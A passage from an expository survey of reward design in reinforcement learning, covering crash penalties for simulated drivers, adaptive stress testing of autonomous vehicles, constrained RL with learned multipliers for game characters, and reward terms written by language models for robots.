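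They then varied the target from 1 to 39 with their new network. Raising it made the cars safer, with most of the improvement at low targets. It also made them more realistic at first, because a car that leaves the road is a poor imitation of the recorded drivers. Raising it further made the cars less realistic, as avoiding crashes began to outweigh imitating those drivers. The best target was 9 for one set of recordings and 33 for the other, so a designer can't simply reuse the same target on new data.

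### Penalties for a hundred cars

RAIL, the algorithm in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, puts many imitators on the same road. This is harder than imitating one driver among recorded cars, because each imitator's mistakes become part of the others' surroundings. An earlier algorithm had trained a single policy and used it to drive every car, but its cars still collided, left the road and braked hard too often. RAIL keeps the shared policy and adds three penalties to the critic's reward:

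- R for a collision with another car
- R for driving at least 10 cm off the road
- R/2 for braking at 3 m/s² or more.

If a car does several of these at once, only the largest penalty applies, so a car that leaves the road and hits something is not penalized twice.

In the binary version, each penalty applies in full or not at all. The smooth version raises two of them gradually. The off-road penalty begins half a metre inside the road's edge, and the braking penalty grows from zero at 2 m/s² to its full size at 3 m/s². The car is therefore penalised before it leaves the road or brakes hard, much as Hao's proximity penalty applied before the robot arm touched a pillar. The researchers tried values of R between 0 and 5,000 and got the best results with 2,000 for the binary version and 1,000 for the smooth one.

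They trained on 15 minutes of traffic from Highway 101 in California and tested on the following half hour. In each test, the policy controlled 100 cars for 20 seconds. Cars trained with penalties had fewer collisions, left the road less and braked hard less often than cars trained without them. They also stayed closer to the real cars' speeds and positions, and closer with the smooth version than with the binary one.

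A penalty on collisions would be expected to reduce them, so the better evidence is that the number of lane changes and the time gaps between cars, which no penalty covers, also moved closer to those of the human drivers. This is probably because a collision disturbs everyone behind it, so preventing collisions makes the rest of the traffic more normal. However, the researchers trained three policies at each setting and kept the best, and they also tuned R, which gave RAIL more chances to do well than a method without penalties.

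### What the penalties remove

The RAIL paper also proves a result that bears on *InfoGAIL*'s claim. Treating the penalised actions as a forbidden set, it shows that training approaches the policy closest to the human's among those that never take a forbidden action. Closeness here compares how often each policy takes each action in each state. If the recorded drivers never take a forbidden action, the policy can imitate them exactly and the penalties do no harm. When the drivers do take forbidden actions, the policy leaves those actions out, which the paper calls a truncation effect.

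The claim of not interfering therefore holds only when the recorded drivers already obey the rule. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* presents this as the expected case, with the example that drivers stay on the road. It is less obviously true of braking, since drivers sometimes brake harder than 3 m/s², often for good reason.

The proof also assumes an outright ban, a perfect critic in every round and networks that can represent any function. The paper warns that these assumptions may not hold exactly, and its algorithm replaces the ban with a finite penalty. The critic's scores work against this penalty. By the paper's analysis, the best critic scores an action by how much more often the human takes it than the policy does, so as the policy brakes hard less and less often, the critic begins to reward hard braking as a sign of human driving.

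A small example shows where the two forces balance. Suppose a driver can only brake hard or not, people brake hard 4% of the time, and the policy does so in a fraction x of cases. The squared gap between them is (0.04 − x)² for braking and the same again for not braking. With a penalty r for each hard brake, training minimises

2(0.04 − x)² + rx

The minimum is at x = 0.04 − r/4. A penalty of 0.08 therefore halves the rate of hard braking from the human 4% to 2%, and a penalty of 0.16 or more eliminates it, as in the proof. These values are on this example's scale and can't be compared with R = 2,000.

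This might be an improvement in a game, but it could be a serious flaw in a safety test, because a car that has only met gentle traffic hasn't shown that it can cope with a driver who slams on the brakes. The imitators in the earlier algorithm did brake hard too often, so RAIL's penalties corrected a real fault. But the penalties should reduce hard braking only to the human rate, and a fixed penalty does that only if someone tunes it to.

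Another limitation named in the RAIL paper is that its cars all drive alike, because their shared policy learns an average of the recorded drivers. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gets variety by varying the reward. It uses no human critic, and its reward is a weighted sum of terms for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort. Each car gets its own random weights at the start of each episode, and the policy receives them as part of its input. A single policy thus learns a range of driving styles, and the user can choose among them after training. *RLFTSim* (2026) takes a model trained by imitation and trains it further on a measure of realism. A tester who needs a particular situation can add a reward for reaching a given goal.

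### Training the traffic to cause a crash

Crashes are rare in realistic traffic, so waiting for one can take a very long time. Adaptive stress testing searches for them by keeping the car's policy fixed while a learner controls the things around it. Lee and colleagues devised the method in 2015 for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each step, the learner chooses the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensor readings of their positions and speeds.

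Corso and colleagues used this reward for the learner:

- 0 when the car fails, by hitting or coming too close to someone
- −10,000 − 1,000 × the final distance between car and pedestrian, if time runs out without a failure
- −M for every other step, where M measures how far the learner's choice departs from ordinary behaviour.

If a pedestrian walks almost normally into the car's path and the step penalties total 40, the return is −40. If the pedestrian has to sprint, the penalties might total 300. If the pedestrian stops two metres short, the return is below −12,000. Any plausible failure has a higher return than a near miss, and the most ordinary failure has the highest return. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2019) write in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the distance penalty only guides the learner towards the car early in training.

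The weights affect which crashes the learner finds. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward to test the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Raising the fixed penalty for failing to cause a crash from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the share of episodes that ended in a crash from 72% to 96%. But the sensor errors behind those crashes became much less probable, so the extra crashes were less realistic.

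Corso and colleagues saw two problems with the base reward. It led to crashes that no car could have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary vehicle, and it kept leading to the same crash. Engineers learn little from either. The reward does not depend on how well the car drove or on what the learner has already found, so the researchers made one change for each problem.

### Counting only the crashes that are the car's fault

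The first change makes a crash count only if the car drove improperly beforehand. Corso and colleagues took their definition of improper driving from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017. Under these rules, the safe distance depends on each party's speed, reaction time and braking. For a car that reacts instantly and approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, it is v²/2a, where a is the required braking. At 11.1 m/s (40 km/h), with a set to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, this comes to 9 metres. If the car is closer than that, it has to brake at least that hard. If the danger comes from the side, the car only has to avoid moving sideways towards it.

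A program can check these rules at every time step. Corso and colleagues call the fraction of improper steps f. Under their new reward, the learner succeeds only if the car crashes and f is above a chosen threshold. They also replaced the distance in the end-of-episode penalty with f, assuming that a car that drives improperly for longer is closer to an accident that would be its fault.

The printed formula penalises improper driving by the car, which is the behaviour the search is meant to find. An episode that ends without a qualifying crash earns −α − βf. With the base reward's values of α = 10,000 and β = 1,000, the learner gets −10,000 if the car drove perfectly and −10,300 if it drove improperly 30% of the time. The corresponding term in the base reward penalises distance from a failure, so a consistent version here would penalise good driving by the car. The minus sign in front of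 βf is therefore probably a misprint. If the code had the same error, the search might still have worked, because a qualifying crash still earned 0, but the term would have steered the learner towards episodes in which the car drove well.

They tested the change with one car and one pedestrian, drawing 1,000 episodes from each trained learner. In most of the crashes found with the base reward, the car drove properly throughout. With the new reward, every crash included some improper driving, which in most cases took up more than a quarter of the episode. In one typical crash from the first group, the pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car. In one from the second, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian right in front of it, which is more useful to know about.

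This shows that the learner found what the new reward favoured. But the researchers measured success by the same quantity they rewarded, so the result isn't independent evidence that the crashes were more informative. The car was also controlled by a simple driver model on a nearly empty road. Koren and colleagues say their version of the model isn't safe, because it ignores anyone who hasn't yet stepped into the road.

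The rules can make the search discard crashes that expose that weakness, the model's best-known fault. Suppose someone runs out from the kerb when the car is already too close to stop. The danger comes from the side and the car isn't moving sideways, so under the rules it has done nothing improper. A careful driver would have slowed down on seeing a person at the kerb, but the rules consider a car's response only once a collision is imminent. The search would therefore discard this crash by definition.

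The numbers in the rules also affect which crashes the search finds. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11.1 m/s, and the car immediately brakes at half the acceleration of gravity, it needs 12.6 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. If the rules require braking at 0.7 times gravity, the car braked too gently and the crash counts. If they require only 0.4, the car braked harder than required and the search ignores the crash. Corso and colleagues advise industrial users to choose these parameters carefully for this reason.

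In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) train another vehicle to cause crashes, then replay each crash with a reference driver in place of the tested car. If the reference driver avoids the collision, they count the tested car as at fault. This test is better than checking whether the car broke a rule, since it concerns the outcome, but the result still depends on the choice of reference driver. In the same set of crashes, the car was at fault in 88.7% under a model from a United Nations regulation, 79.7% under a Japanese industry model, and 97.1% under one based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It was at fault under all three models in 73.8% of crashes.

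The reference drivers can brake but not steer. In recordings from roundabouts, where steering matters more, the share of crashes attributed to the car under the first model fell to 57.5%. A driver who could steer might have avoided some of the others. The check is still worth making, because when Xiao and colleagues applied it to crashes from STRIVE, a well-known generator from 2022, only 7.3% were attributed to the tested car.

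*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simpler test, which counts a crash as avoidable if at any instant the car had five metres of free space beside it, or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. Taken literally, this counts almost any crash that began on an open road as avoidable, and the paper treats the result as weak evidence. *SaFeR* (2026) applies a constraint earlier, to keep the generator from producing situations in which a crash is inevitable.

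Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) keep the check inside the reward in *Dynasto*. They warn that a learner can hack a crash reward with wild manoeuvres that no car could survive. Their learner drives a second car on a two-lane road and gets a bonus of 30 for a crash only if it kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. After an invalid crash, it gets a penalty that grows with the shortfall in distance, which guides it towards valid crashes. It found more valid failures with this reward than a learner rewarded for every crash. So did a third method that fixed the second car's actions in advance, even though it couldn't react to the tested car.

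*Dynasto* gives the learner a bonus of up to 1 for each step it spends closer to the other car than the safe distance. An episode lasts 40 steps, so without discounting, the learner could earn almost 40 by staying close without crashing, more than the reward for a valid crash. *Dynasto* discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, which limits the total from staying close to 17.4, so crashing remains the better choice.

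### Rewarding crashes unlike the earlier ones

Corso and colleagues' second change was a novelty reward. When the learner causes a failure, it gets a bonus instead of 0, based on how much the failure differs from those it has already found. To measure the difference between two failures, the program divides each path into the same number of segments and averages the distances between the centres of matching segments. The bonus is the new failure's average difference from the earlier ones, multiplied by a weight.

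For this test they used two cars, one behind the other, and a pedestrian on each side of the crossing. A failure meant that the front car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or that the two cars came that close to each other. They asked for 25 failures and gave both searches the same number of iterations:

| Type of failure | Base reward | With novelty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches the car | 25 | 15 |
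| Car approaches the pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car approaches the first | 0 | 6 |

With the base reward, all 25 crashes were the same event: the front car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it. The novelty reward led to two new types of crash, including four cases in which the front car didn't brake enough. It used no information about fault and only made the search spread out. But the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 crashes. Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes for later work, and their counts come from one small scenario, so the exact split is weak evidence.

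The measure has two weaknesses. It compares where the cars and people went, so the same mistake made three metres further along the road counts as new. It can also reward repeats, because it averages the distance to all earlier failures. Suppose failures lie along a line and the learner has found one at position 0 and two at position 10. A second failure at 0 has an average distance of 6.7 from these three, while a failure at 5, which would be new, has an average distance of only 5, so the repeat gets more reward. Using the distance to the nearest earlier failure instead would give the repeat no reward.

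*MAPLE* (2026) avoids the first weakness, though it still averages over pairs. It rewards variety among eight simulated road users by comparing how they drive, including their acceleration, how well they keep to the lane and whether they obey traffic lights. In *AED* (2025), which doesn't measure novelty, language models write three separate rewards, for collisions from the left, from the right and from behind, and a learner trains on each. Three runs found all or nearly all of the three types, more than three runs with one hand-written reward did. This works well when the tester can list the types beforehand, but it doesn't reward finding types that aren't on the list.

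The original problem also occurs when testing commercial software. Warner and colleagues mention a dissimilarity term as a possible addition, but they searched the truck planner for crashes without one. Their learner altered the planner's estimate of the position of a vehicle cutting in. It caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test episodes, while ordinary random simulation caused none in 2,000, but the collisions followed much the same pattern. Before the collision, the learner also added errors in the wrong direction that did not help cause it. The researchers attribute these errors to the learner's pursuit of reward.

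They also tried a method that uses no reward. It trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of the sensor errors so far, generates new ones and repeats. In 300 episodes it produced only nine collisions, but these were more varied and much more probable. The truck couldn't have braked hard enough to avoid four of them, and the other five were failures of the planner.

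## Game characters: limits on behaviour in place of hand-set weights

A workable size for RAIL's driving penalties was found by trial and error. Game developers have to do the same for more requirements at once. Ubisoft, a games company, trained a character to cross a complex map. The character reached its goal, but it jumped unnecessarily and kept swinging its view around. Another agent, trained to fight in the game *For Honor*, learned to run away and ambush its opponent, a tactic that worked only because the scripted opponent had a weakness. Both agents maximised their reward without behaving as their designers intended.

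The usual way to correct a game character's unwanted behaviours is to add a penalty for each one and retrain with different weights until the character looks right. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* calls this work "laborious and mind-numbingly boring", since each training run can take hours. In the paper's example, an agent slid along walls on the way to a goal. When the researchers set the reward for avoiding walls too high, the agent went to the point farthest from any wall and stayed there.

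Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much harder it becomes to find working penalty weights as requirements are added. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the task reward, and trained an agent for every combination. With only the marker penalty, all seven agents met the requirement and many also did the task well. With the lava penalty added, 2 of 49 agents met both requirements and did the task well. With all three penalties, none of 343 did. A finer grid or a better search might have found a combination that works, but each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations in this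 grid by seven.

### Stating a rate and letting training find the weight

Roy and colleagues ask the designer to specify how often a behaviour may occur instead of giving it a weight. For each requirement, the designer writes a detector that outputs 1 at every time step where the agent shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average output is the share of time the agent spends on the behaviour, so the designer can state the limit as a percentage. Ubisoft's example is a limit of 10% on jumping, which still lets the character jump when it has to. Most designers would find that easier to choose than how many points to deduct for each jump.

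A requirement to do something is rewritten as a limit on not doing it. For example, "look at the marker 90% of the time" becomes "look away at most 10% of the time". This avoids giving the agent a bonus for looking, which it could keep collecting instead of finishing the task.

Constrained reinforcement learning is the general name for maximising one reward subject to limits on other quantities. A common tool for it is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the training program adjusts as it goes. With two limits, the agent learns from the reward

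R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂

where each C is a detector's output and each λ is its multiplier. At intervals, the program measures how often each behaviour has occurred recently and updates its multiplier:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured rate − permitted rate)

Here η is a small step size, and λ never goes below zero. The penalty grows while the agent breaks the limit and shrinks while the agent keeps it. If the agent would keep the limit even without the penalty, the penalty falls to zero.

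At any given moment, this is ordinary reward augmentation, with −C as the added term and λ as its weight. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the method as training on "cost-augmented rewards" while updating the multipliers in parallel. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) keeps the multiplier fixed, so it is again a hand-set weight.

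In the delivery robot example, the detour became the best route once the penalty exceeded 1.5 per flowerbed square. Suppose the gardener doesn't know this and allows one trampled square per hundred trips, and the program updates the multiplier after every trip. At first the robot takes route A and tramples two squares each time, so the multiplier climbs. Just above 1.5, the robot switches to route B. The multiplier then falls very slowly, because the robot is only 0.01 squares per trip under its limit. When the multiplier drops below 1.5, the robot takes route A once, which pushes the multiplier back up. In the long run the robot takes route A once in 200 trips, which is exactly its limit, and the gardener never has to calculate the 1.5.

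### Many limits at once

If the agent takes a long time to learn to stay within a limit, the limit's multiplier keeps growing and the policy updates become too large. Roy and colleagues simulated this by forbidding an agent ever to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replacing the rule with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the agent's performance collapsed. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the weights on the task and on all the limits so that they always add up to 1, although one limit can still dominate.

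However, this rescaling can leave the task with almost no weight. Each weight is proportional to eᶻ, and a limit's z rises while the agent breaks that limit. If five limits have all reached z = 3 and the task's z stays at 0, the task gets about 1% of the total weight, so the agent has little to gain from reaching its goal.

To solve this, the researchers treated success at the task as another limit, for example by requiring the agent to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. The multiplier for success rises while the agent falls short of that limit. The task reward then uses either its own weight or the success multiplier, whichever is larger. The paper calls this a bootstrap constraint. In the example, if z for success has also reached 3, the weight on the task reward rises to about 17%. Success comes only at the end of an episode, but the task reward also includes a small reward for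 each step closer to the goal, so increasing its weight gives the agent more to learn from.

Roy and colleagues tested the method in the arena and in a much larger world with multi-storey buildings, mountains, tunnels and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. They set these limits:

| Behaviour | Arena | Larger world |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the marker | at most 10% | at most 10% |
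| Off the ground | at most 40% | at most 40% |
| In lava | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
| Below the minimum energy | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Above the speed limit | at most 1% | no limit |
| Reaching the goal | at least 99% | at least 80% |

Without limits, agents in the arena learned the task quickly but ignored all five preferences. With one limit at a time, they stayed within it and completed the task. With all five limits but no requirement to succeed, they stayed within the limits but never learned to reach the goal. Adding the success requirement solved this, and the bootstrap constraint made learning much faster. In the larger world, the agent completed the task within its four limits, though training took up to 50 million steps.

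The grid search isn't quite a fair comparison, because its agents trained for 3 million steps and the agents with five limits trained for 10 million. The experiments also measured behaviour only by the rates that had limits. They didn't test whether players found the characters more natural, which Ubisoft had wanted to improve.

### When the average is right and every episode is wrong

Suppose a designer scores each episode of a character's play for task and style. Rushing scores 10 for task and 0 for style, posing scores 0 and 10, and moderate play scores 4 and 4. If the reward weights task by w and style by 1 − w, rushing earns 10w, posing earns 10(1 − w) and moderate play earns 4. Whatever the value of w, either rushing or posing earns at least 5, so no weights make moderate play the best choice. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020)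 describes this limitation of weighted sums as well known, and *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found it again in Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard test environment.

Replacing the weights with a limit on average style doesn't produce moderate play either. If style has to average at least 4, the best solution is to rush in 60% of episodes and pose in 40%, for averages of 6 on task and 4 on style. This beats moderate play by two points on task and equals it on style. But a designer who wanted every episode to be moderate gets a character that ignores either style or the task in each one.

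The multiplier produces this mixture by switching the agent between rushing and posing. The agent now earns its task score plus λ times its style score, so it rushes when λ is below 1 and poses when λ is above 1. Each rushing episode falls 4 short of the limit and raises λ by 4η, while each posing episode exceeds the limit by 6 and lowers λ by 6η. These changes cancel out when there are six rushing episodes for every four posing ones. If training stops at an arbitrary moment, the final policy may only rush or only pose.

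Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show the same switching in a monitoring task. An agent moves between a hub and two rooms. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the hub. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each point does this perfectly. But fixed multipliers make the agent either return to the hub as often as it can or stay in one room for good, unless all three places give the same reward. In that case every policy scores equally, so the reward doesn't favour the right one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multipliers after training and give them to the policy as an input, so that the agent switches when it has neglected a room for too long. Under their assumptions, this guarantees the required shares over a long run,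 but not over short periods.

If the designer cares only about averages, the mixture is better. Rushing and posing equally often averages 5 for task and 5 for style, which beats moderate play on both. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when policies can randomise, weights can recover every trade-off that no other policy beats, though sometimes, as here, only as one of several tied policies. In other settings, a good average is not enough. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the example of a dam, where nobody should accept a policy that has some chance of draining the reservoir onto a nearby town, however good its other outcomes.

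*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a criterion that is applied to each complete episode before averaging across episodes. Suppose an episode's value is the lower of its two scores. Moderate play then gets 4, and rushing and posing each get 0, so every mixture of the two also gets 0. Averaging the scores first would give the 60-to-40 mixture a 4 and an equal mixture a 5.

The designer can get moderate play by changing the detector to output 1 for each episode with a style score below 4, and permitting this in 1% of episodes. Rushing more often than that would break the limit, and posing earns no task reward, so the best policy is moderate in 99% of episodes. A hand-set penalty on the same detector would also work at any value above 6, because rushing would then return less than the 4 that moderate play returns. The moderate play therefore comes from judging whole episodes, and the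 multiplier only saves the designer from having to find the threshold of 6.

### Limits that training fails to meet

A designer can write down a limit that no policy can keep, or that training never reaches. Two of the Ubisoft paper's authors met this problem when they took the method to driving. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a vision-language model to plan a car's path. They required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the right direction of travel in 99% of cases each. These are the results on real scenes:

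| | Before this training | Best hand-set weights | Learned multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 95.3% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| On the drivable area | 78.9% | 76.5% | 92.8% |
| Right direction | 97.8% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| Progress along the route | 83.6% | 89.0% | 79.6% |

With hand-set weights, the car gained progress but got worse on all three safety measures. With learned multipliers, it lost some progress but improved on all three measures, though it didn't quite reach 99% on any of them. On harder, synthetic scenes, it stayed on the drivable area only 83.0% of the time. A rule-based planner with access to privileged information did so only 90.6% of the time, so 99% may have been out of reach on those scenes. The researchers tried only two sets of hand-set weights, and a longer search might have found weights that came closer to the results with learned multipliers.

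Girgis and colleagues also found that a multiplier can lose its intended effect when combined with a common training method for language models. The method scores each attempt against a group of other attempts and divides the result by the group's spread. If the program adds up the task reward and the penalties first, the spread depends on the multipliers, so raising one changes the influence of every other term. The researchers divided each term by its own spread before weighting it, which raised the share of scenes in which the car stayed on the drivable area from 88.7% to 92.8%.

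A limit can also hold in training and fail elsewhere. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model a budget of 2,000 tokens per answer, with a multiplier that rose when answers ran over. The budget applied to the average because hard problems need longer answers. On four mathematics tests, the model used 52% fewer tokens than before and lost 0.78 percentage points of accuracy. But its answers averaged 2,462 tokens, above the budget, ranging from 1,556 on one test to 3,976 on a test of competition problems.

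Liu and colleagues also capped the multiplier λ at about 1 for this budget. A correct answer scores 1 minus λ times the fraction by which it exceeds the budget. At λ = 1, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a short wrong answer. With a higher λ, the wrong answer would score better. The cap protects accuracy, but it may also stop the penalty from growing before the model meets its budget.

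*Leash* (2025) adjusts a length penalty in much the same way. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead sets a minimum for performance and shortens answers as far as that allows. Microsoft Research likewise set a minimum task score for its wall-hugging agent. If the agent loses one point per second, a designer can require a score of at least −15, which allows it 15 seconds, and the program then raises the weight on style until the agent slows to that time. When the researchers set the minimum at the agent's starting performance, its behaviour hardly changed, because it had no task reward to give up for style.

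They had earlier tried giving the style reward as a difference of potentials, and reported that the agent kept its task score and also showed the style. A reward of this form can't change which policy is optimal, so the agent probably showed the style because training stopped short of the optimum.

### The detector still decides

Ubisoft assumes only "that we can detect the behavior" and says that writing a detector is usually straightforward. This is plausible for jumping or standing in lava, because the game engine tracks the character's position. Running away, as the *For Honor* agent did, is harder to detect as a fault because good fighters also retreat. When a style is hard to define, Microsoft Research has designers choose one clip from each of several pairs of short clips and trains a network to predict their choices. In its simple navigation task, 50 comparisons were enough.

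A faulty detector can do as much damage under a limit as under a fixed penalty. With the gardener's faulty camera, which detects flowers on both routes, a limit of one square per hundred trips keeps the robot at home at least 99% of the time. The multiplier settles at 3, where all three choices tie. The measured rate then equals the gardener's limit, so checking whether the robot keeps its limits would not reveal the fault.

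In the doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) accepts that some behaviours don't suit a detector and that adjusting the weights makes training longer. Roy still suggests using constraints by default, because in practice they save several rounds of redesigning the reward. That seems likely given that all 343 grid-search runs failed, but it is the judgement of one of the method's inventors, not a finding from a study of designers at work.

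The games industry remains cautious about learned characters. *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games* (2025) cites a recent study which concluded that behaviour trees, a way of organising hand-written rules, are still more practical. *UBCL* (2025) trains a single policy on many target levels of traits such as aggressiveness, mobility and cooperation, so a designer can ask for a different style without retraining. In a custom multiplayer game, the agents matched score-based targets most closely and were less accurate on cooperation and mobility.

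## Robots and teammates: reward terms made from a user's wishes

The methods for game characters depend on a designer who can write a detector or set up training on labelled clips. Someone who wants a household robot to walk softly at night usually can't do either. But they can describe what they want, point out where the robot went wrong, or turn a setting up or down, and researchers have built systems that make reward terms from each of these kinds of input. These terms have to change the robot's behaviour, so they lack potential-based shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

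### Describing the wish in words

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) presents L2HR, which turns written instructions into added reward terms. It works with agents that have two policies. The upper policy picks the next subtask, such as fetching food, and has a primary reward for completing the task. The lower policy picks the individual movements and has a primary reward for completing the current subtask. L2HR keeps both rewards and adds a term to each. The upper term can depend on which subtask the agent has just finished, and the lower term on which subtask it is doing now.

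In one test, a simulated rescue robot had to deliver food and medical kits. Its instructions were to finish delivering one type before starting the other, and to avoid danger zones while carrying anything. The language model GPT-4o wrote an upper term that adds 5 to the reward when the robot has just delivered one type and goes to fetch more of the same. Its lower term subtracts 5 for each step in a danger zone during a delivery.

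The prompt includes parts of the simulator's code, the list of subtasks and the rough size of the task reward. The language model uses that size to choose bonuses large enough to affect behaviour but too small to outweigh the task reward. The language model therefore sets the weights, whereas the constrained methods for game characters adjust them during training.

L2HR generates eight versions of each term and discards any that don't run or that use unavailable variables. It trains a lower policy with each remaining lower term and keeps the terms whose policies still complete their subtasks. It then does the same for the upper terms and returns every combination of terms whose policies still complete the whole task. It doesn't revise the versions that fail.

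Qian and colleagues compared L2HR with the task reward alone and with a "flat" term, which GPT-4o wrote from the same wishes but which could depend only on the current state and movement. In a second test, a household robot had to carry apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between them and keeping away from a stool when dealing with eggs. In a third, a cook had to chop tomatoes, onions and lettuce in that order. These are the shares of policies that followed the instructions as well as possible, counting only policies that completed the task for the two kinds of added term:

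| Test | Task reward only | Flat term | Two-level terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Household | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

The figure of 69.2% is 9 of the 13 policies left from 24 attempts, after the other 11 had failed a check or the task. L2HR returns all the surviving policies without picking the best, so someone still has to choose one.

In the kitchen, the main advantage of the two-level terms was that they were easier to write. An expert's flat term worked every time, but GPT-4o wrote a working one only once. At the upper level, chopping an onion is a named subtask, while a flat term has to use coordinates to identify what the cook is chopping.

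For the rescue robot, Qian and colleagues argue that no flat term can express the rule about delivery order, because the robot can be in the same state after delivering either type. As in the earlier example of the two doorways, a flat term could still get the robot to follow the rule, but only by fixing which type comes first. For example, it could penalise picking up medical kits while any food remains, so that the robot delivers all the food first.

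GPT-4o didn't find that solution. One of its flat terms gives a bonus for picking up the type "recently delivered", but the code sets that type to −1, with a comment that the value will be inferred from context. No object has type −1, so the robot never receives the bonus. L2HR checks only that the code runs without errors and that the robot can still complete its task, so code like this can pass. In the household test, the robot was worse at avoiding the stool with flat terms than with no added term. Many of them penalised being near the stool only when the robot picked up or put down an object, and not on the way there.

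The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, divided them between the two levels and prepared the code excerpts. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can write reward terms, but not that a novice could get the same results.

### Revising a reward after watching the robot

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, unlike L2HR, examines how the trained robot behaves. A robot dog trained to trot may get a high reward for moving forward while pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs. This gait would be visible in a video but may not show up in the training statistics.

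ROOT writes a few initial rewards and then repeats a cycle:

1. One language model proposes an earlier reward to return to and a change to make. A second criticises the proposal, and a third turns the discussion into instructions.
2. A language model writes the new reward, and the program trains a policy on it from scratch.
3. A video model watches the result and describes how it differs from the request.

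The system stores each experiment, including failures, as a branch under the reward it modified, along with the code, policy, measurements and video description. If several changes make the behaviour worse, ROOT can return to an earlier partial success. The prompts warn against continuing a branch after two or more revisions without improvement, and instruct the models to rely on the measurements if they conflict with the video description.

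ROOT rewrites the whole reward each time instead of augmenting one, though the same cycle could revise an added term.

Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven tasks with four simulated robots. The tasks included making a robot dog trot, pace and canter, and making a four-legged "ant" creep like a spider or crawl sideways like a crab. The researchers compared ROOT with five earlier methods that also use language models, including Eureka, which revises reward code using training statistics. Three video models that had not taken part in the search rated the behaviours for posture and coordination. ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5, and the best earlier method averaged 3.56. On performance measures computed from the simulator, ROOT came first or second on every task.

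The record of past experiments seems to matter a great deal. On the two ant tasks and the canter, the average measured score was 51.2% with the full system, 10.7% without the record, and 1.9% without either the record or the video descriptions. The researchers didn't test the system with the record but without the video descriptions. They measured variation by rerunning the selected policies, not by repeating the searches, so part of the gap could be luck.

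They then ran the trotting policy on a real robot dog without further training, and the robot kept the diagonal leg pattern. Its steps were more regular than with the manufacturer's controller, but that controller came closer on average to moving the diagonal legs at exactly the same time.

### Marking what went wrong

A user may recognise bad behaviour without being able to describe it beforehand. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) introduces ITERS, a method that trains an agent for a while on a reward that may be wrong, then shows the user the ten episodes with the highest reward. The user marks where an unwanted stretch begins and ends, and says which feature, action or rule makes it unwanted.

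The program keeps the part the user named and randomises the rest, producing 10,000 variations of the marked stretch. If the complaint is about changing lanes, for example, the variations keep the car's lane position and change everything else. This discourages the system from blaming incidental details, such as where the other cars were. A neural network learns to predict how many times the user has marked similar behaviour, and training continues with

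task reward − λ × predicted number of marks

The paper prints a plus sign but describes the term as a penalty. The penalty grows each time the user marks the same fault. The count of marks never goes down, whereas a multiplier can.

In the simplest test, an agent on a small grid received 1 for reaching its goal, lost 1 for each step forward and lost nothing for turning. Reaching a goal four steps away returns 1 − 4 = −3, while turning on the spot returns 0, so the agent turned forever. It learned to reach the goal after an average of three marks against turning four times in a row. An agent managing a shop's stock needed an average of 4.34 marks to stop ordering more than five times a week. A simulated car needed 123.33 to stop changing lanes too often, probably because there are many more ways to change lanes too often.

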